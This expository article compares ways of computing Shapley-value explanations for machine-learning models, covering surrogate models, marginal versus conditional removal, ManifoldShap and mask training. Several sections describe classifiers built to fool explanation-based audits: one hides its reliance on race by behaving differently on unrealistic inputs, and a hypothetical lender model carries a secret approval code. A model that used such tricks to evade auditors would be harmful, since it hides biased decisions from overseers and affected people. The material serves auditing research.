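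Training $g$ on complete rows, as Richman and Wüthrich do, reduces $r$ rather than distributing it across the features. It does not directly improve the values of $g$ when only some features are hidden.

We could also try to correct the attributions themselves. Shapley values are linear, so

$$\phi(v) = \phi(g) + \phi(v - g),$$

and we could compute the first term and estimate the second by sampling. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which divides the credit for a text-to-image model among the people who contributed its training data, cites recent work by Witter and colleagues that corrects tree-based surrogates in this way. But the correction needs values of $v$ to compare with $g$, and we usually have those only for the full and empty sets. The method could correct an amortized explainer's errors relative to $g$, but not $g$'s errors relative to $v$.

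### Credit for features the model ignores

In the two-feature example, $f(x) = x_1$, yet a perfect surrogate gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of 0.20. This value comes from the conditional expectation itself, not from an error in copying $f$. Whether the nonzero value is a flaw depends on what we want an attribution to measure.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is a flaw. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as a person's age, from the number that someone enters into the model. In the world, age and income may influence each other. Inside the computer, the inputs simply determine the output. To measure an input's effect, we should therefore set its value and leave the other inputs alone. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for such interventions,

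$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is marginal removal. Conditioning on $x_S$ also changes the distribution of the hidden features, so it mixes the effect of $x_S$ with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it.

In the two-feature example, marginal removal gives $v(\{2\}) = 0.5$ instead of 0.9, because $x_1$ keeps its usual distribution when we reveal $x_2$. The Shapley values for the row $(1,1)$ are then 0.50 and 0. Janzing and colleagues use the same $f$ with two features that always agree. Conditional removal then gives each feature 0.25, so the attributions don't show which one $f$ uses. They conclude that SHAP was wrong to define removal conditionally, and that the marginal version, which it treated as an approximation, is the correct definition. On this view, making a surrogate more accurate doesn't fix the explanation,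 because the surrogate estimates the wrong quantity.

Frye and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this kind of case. If two features always agree, then $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ give the same output on every real input. Marginal removal still gives all the credit to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second. The same thing can happen whenever one column is a function of the others. If the other columns determine a person's gender, a developer can replace gender in the formula with a function of those columns. The new model does not use the gender column but treats every real person as before. Frye and colleagues therefore want attributions to measure how the output depends on the information in a feature, not on where the feature appears in the formula.

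They tested this with a neural network that predicts from 13 census features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained the network further with a penalty on

$$\bigl|f(x \text{ with sex} = 1) - f(x \text{ with sex} = 0)\bigr|,$$

which discourages it from changing its output when only the entry for sex changes. The altered network had the same test accuracy and made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. The conditional values explained the two networks similarly and still gave credit to sex.

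Those conditional values came from Frye and colleagues' generative model, and the experiment did not test a surrogate. An accurate surrogate should give similar values because it estimates the same conditional expectation.

The result also doesn't settle the argument, because both attributions are correct. The penalty left the altered network almost unaffected by edits to the entry for sex, so a marginal value of zero is right. But knowing someone's sex still helps us predict the network's output, so a positive conditional value is right too. It would be positive even for a network that had never received the sex column, as long as it used other columns correlated with sex. The 98.5% agreement doesn't prove that the altered network replaced sex with those columns, because a network that relied on sex only slightly could stop using it without changing many predictions.

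### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call marginal values true to the model and conditional values true to the data. They argue that the choice between them should depend on the application.

In one of their experiments, they used health records of 25,535 Americans to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not receive body mass index (BMI), but when they added BMI to the list of features to explain, it got conditional credit and the other features' importance fell. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which features we choose to list, including features the model doesn't use.

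A surrogate can be useful for detecting whether a model depends indirectly on a feature it doesn't receive. For example, a lender that leaves race out of its model could train a surrogate that receives race as an extra input, then check whether race helps predict the model's outputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest using conditional values to find this dependence, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find it.

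One experiment supporting marginal Shapley values used a logistic regression trained on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were set, in order, to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking used marginal values rather than conditional ones.

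For a linear model, this result follows almost directly from the definition. The marginal Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its mean. Setting the feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly this amount. So the experiment confirms that marginal values describe what happens when someone edits the model's inputs. It is less informative about what a rejected applicant should do, because a person who earns more or pays off a debt usually changes several columns at once. Predicting the result would take a causal model of the features, and Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that such models are unknown in the vast majority of applications.

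Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued for conditional values with an experiment on gene data. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets most coefficients to zero. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley value found more of the true 40 than ranking them by marginal value, because the conditional values also gave credit to the dropped genes.

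An Elastic Net, a different model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, solved the same problem about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours to calculate. So a researcher who wants to learn about the data may do better by changing the model than by changing the explanation method.

These are the main uses for each kind of value:

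| What someone wants to know | Suitable values |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model use, and would editing one change the output? | Marginal |
| Does the output depend on a sensitive attribute, even indirectly? | Conditional, for example from a surrogate |
| Which measurements are informative about the outcome? | Conditional, or marginal values of a model that spreads credit |
| What would happen if a person's circumstances changed? | Neither; this takes a causal model |

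Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider marginal values best for most uses of explainable AI, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. The 2022 survey, which shares three of its four authors with their paper, recommends marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for finding hidden dependencies.

*InstaSHAP* (2025), which uses masked surrogates, objects that Janzing and colleagues consider only what causes the model to change its prediction. It argues that this interests an engineer, but a scientist wants to know what causes the outcome. The objection identifies a real limit of marginal values, but it doesn't support conditional ones, because a correlation with the outcome is not a cause either. *FW-Shapley* chose a surrogate because it captures the model's reliance on the information in the features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*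 (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as controversial and computes both for four prediction tasks on US census data.

### Behavior outside the training data

The surrogate's training loss uses $f$'s outputs only on the training rows. If two models agree on every input that occurs in the population, they have the same ideal surrogate and therefore the same explanations, however much they differ on other inputs.

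Using a surrogate protects the explanations against a known form of cheating. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used only a sensitive attribute, such as race, on real inputs but switched to harmless features when they detected unrealistic ones. Marginal removal relies mostly on unrealistic inputs, so it mostly measured the harmless behavior and attributed no importance to race. A surrogate learns only from real inputs, where the classifier has to use race to make its biased decisions.

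Taufiq and colleagues tried a version of this attack against several methods, including conditional values from a surrogate. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and a dataset of US communities. For both datasets, the classifier relied only on race for realistic inputs and on two made-up columns for all others. Unlike Slack and colleagues, they correlated these columns with race. They then explained the classifier's outputs for 500 new rows from each dataset. With the surrogate, a made-up column was the top feature more often than race was.

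Correlation alone should not produce this order, although Taufiq and colleagues blame it. Revealing race determines the classifier's output on a realistic input, while revealing a correlated column only makes that output more likely. Revealing race therefore moves the prediction at least as far toward its final value, so an exact conditional Shapley value for race should be at least as large as that of any column that moves the prediction in the same direction. Errors in the surrogate probably contributed, since it had to handle more than 50 features in one dataset and more than 120 in the other. The detector may also have mistaken some real rows for unrealistic ones, in which case the classifier did use the made-up columns on those rows. The experiment is a reason for caution about how surrogates perform in practice, as well as about conditional values.

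The property that defeats this attack also prevents the surrogate from learning behavior that never appears in its training data. Suppose a lender's model approves the half of applicants who have good credit, but also approves anyone who enters a secret code, which nobody in the training data did. The surrogate can't learn about the code, so its explanations will be the same as for a model without it. Explaining ordinary applications with marginal removal won't reveal the code either, because the background rows don't contain it.

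The two methods differ once someone uses the code. Suppose an applicant with bad credit enters the code and is approved, and the model's eight other features are irrelevant. Marginal removal gives the code 0.75 and bad credit −0.25, which add up to the difference between the approval (1) and the average prediction (0.5). If the surrogate ignores the code, it predicts a rejection, so bad credit gets −0.50 and every other feature gets 0. Substituting $f(x)$ for that prediction then adds 0.10 to every feature, so the code gets the same 0.10 as each of the eight irrelevant features.

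Yet here $f(x)$ is 1 and $g(x)$ is 0, the largest disagreement possible. Checking $r$ for each input before explaining it would catch this case and takes one call to each network. But the check detects the problem only if the surrogate extrapolates differently from $f$, and only once an affected input appears.

Failures can stay hidden even without secret code. In Richman and Wüthrich's insurance data, no driver under 25 has the lowest bonus-malus level, which rewards years of driving without an accident. They point out that $f$ can behave arbitrarily for young drivers at that level because no data exist to check it. Methods that shuffle features evaluate $f$ on these combinations anyway, so their results depend partly on arbitrary outputs. A surrogate avoids this problem. But if a young driver with that level applied for insurance, $f$ would set a price, and the surrogate would be extrapolating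 too.

### Rare groups and changing populations

Groups that are rare but present in the data raise a different problem. Taufiq and colleagues prove that two models can agree on almost the whole population and still have very different conditional values. If a classifier's outputs change for only 1% of people, $v(\varnothing)$ changes by at most 0.01, but $v(S)$ can change by as much as 1 if the visible features show that a person belongs to that 1%. $v(S)$ should change in that case, because the model now treats those people differently.

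But a trained surrogate may miss the change. If a group makes up 0.1% of the rows and $g$ is off by 0.5 for all its members, the mean squared error rises by only 0.00025. That is 1% of the surrogate's total error on census data in Frye and colleagues' comparison. Measuring the error separately for each group would reveal the problem, if someone knows which groups to check.

Explanations can also become wrong when the population changes, even if $g$ still matches $f$ on every complete input. Suppose the two features in our example agree in 90% of the training rows but are independent among the people whose predictions we are explaining. When only $x_2 = 1$ is visible, the correct value is now 0.5, but the surrogate still outputs 0.9. It therefore gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of 0.20 instead of the correct conditional value of 0.

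The surrogate's loss on masked rows does rise, from a mean squared error of 0.09 to 0.41 when only $x_2$ is visible. Part of the rise is unavoidable because the lowest possible loss is now 0.25, but a jump this large is a good reason to retrain the surrogate. The check needs only new rows and $f$'s outputs on them, so it can run before anyone knows the true outcomes.

### Restricting marginal removal to realistic inputs

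Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2019 paper with Janzing, propose a compromise that needs no surrogate. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in the hidden features as marginal removal does, but it averages $f$ only over the results that fall in a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs:

$$v_{\mathcal{Z}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

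This formula is for the simple case in which setting one input leaves the others unchanged. In practice, the method needs a classifier to decide whether an input belongs to $\mathcal{Z}$. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$, their values for any observed set also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ outside it.

Taufiq and colleagues simulated the model $f(x) = x_1$ with an unused second feature, $x_2$, that had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. Marginal removal ranked $x_1$ first for all 500 test points. Conditional values, which they computed exactly, ranked $x_2$ first for more than 30% of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for 4%. They then changed $f$ to use $x_2$ as well, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Marginal removal now ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

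ManifoldShap also did well in the two tests with biased classifiers. It ranked race as the top feature for most rows and never ranked a made-up column first. But it used the same region $\mathcal{Z}$ as the attack. A real attacker would choose a boundary without telling the auditor, and ManifoldShap does not protect against changes inside the auditor's region.

The choice of region can also change the attributions substantially. In the two-feature example, the features disagree in 10% of rows. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes those rows, ManifoldShap gives the same values as marginal removal, 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ covers only the most common 90% of the data, the features always agree inside it, so $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$. Both features then get 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 that a surrogate gives the unused feature $x_2$.

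Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less faithful to the inputs' causal effects when realistic data fill only a small part of the input space. Images are an extreme case, since hardly any splice of two images looks real, so the method would have few inputs left to average. Like the surrogate, the method also can't show what $f$ does outside $\mathcal{Z}$, because it deliberately ignores that region.

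### Training the original model on masked inputs

Another way to do without a surrogate is to train $f$ itself to handle missing features. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue for this using text classifiers. If a classifier never saw masked text in training, its response to such text depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. They give the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask symbol, which the model was never trained to classify. Its output for that symbol affects every explanation, even though the training data didn't determine that output.

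They also object to separate evaluation networks such as EVAL-X, because a score from one network may not show whether an explanation is faithful to another. The same objection applies to surrogates.

To solve this, they add a masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label. The copies keep between 5% and 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average. But the models became much better at classifying texts with missing words, by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing the words hardly mattered any more.

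The training also changed how well explanations scored. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve the model's confidence. Compared with the full text, the best sets they found slightly raised the confidence of ordinary models but lowered that of mask-trained models by 15 points. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words that the search selected lowered confidence by 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for mask-trained ones.

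One interpretation is that the ordinary models' better scores are misleading, because it is easier to push a model to extreme confidence with inputs absent from its training. That may well be correct, but the comparison also shows that mask training produces a model that behaves differently, so explanations of the new model can't replace explanations of the original.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea to any amount of masking. They fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on batches in which half of the texts are complete and each of the others has a random share of its words masked, from none to all. Models of this type learn to fill in masked words, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the words missing, and they may lose the ability to handle the mask symbol when fine-tuned for another task.

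To score an explanation, Madsen and colleagues mask the words it ranks as most important, recompute the explanation on what remains, and repeat until no words are left. At each step, they also run a statistical test of whether the model's internal activations look normal for masked text. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar. They tested nine ways of scoring words on 16 datasets, and those that mask words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. They made all of these measurements on the model that would make the predictions, so disagreement between two networks couldn't affect the results.

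*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to select the features that justify its own prediction. During training, the network makes a second prediction with the unselected features masked, and the loss penalizes any difference from the first.

Mask training removes the problem of inaccurate copying, because the explained model and the deployed model are the same, but unused features can still get credit. Suppose the label always equals $x_1$ in the two-feature example, and we train $f$ with random masks. When both features are visible, the output of $f$ need not depend on $x_2$. When only $x_2 = 1$ is visible, the best output is 0.9, the same as for a surrogate, and $x_2$ again gets 0.20 credit.

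Richman and Wüthrich's results suggest another way to end up with a single network. Their surrogate predicted new insurance claims as well as $f$ did, and they note that it could be used for prediction too. An insurer could therefore replace $f$ with $g$, and the explanations would then describe the model that sets the prices. The insurer would have to test $g$ as thoroughly as it had tested $f$, and customers who asked about a price that $f$ had already set would still need an explanation of $f$.
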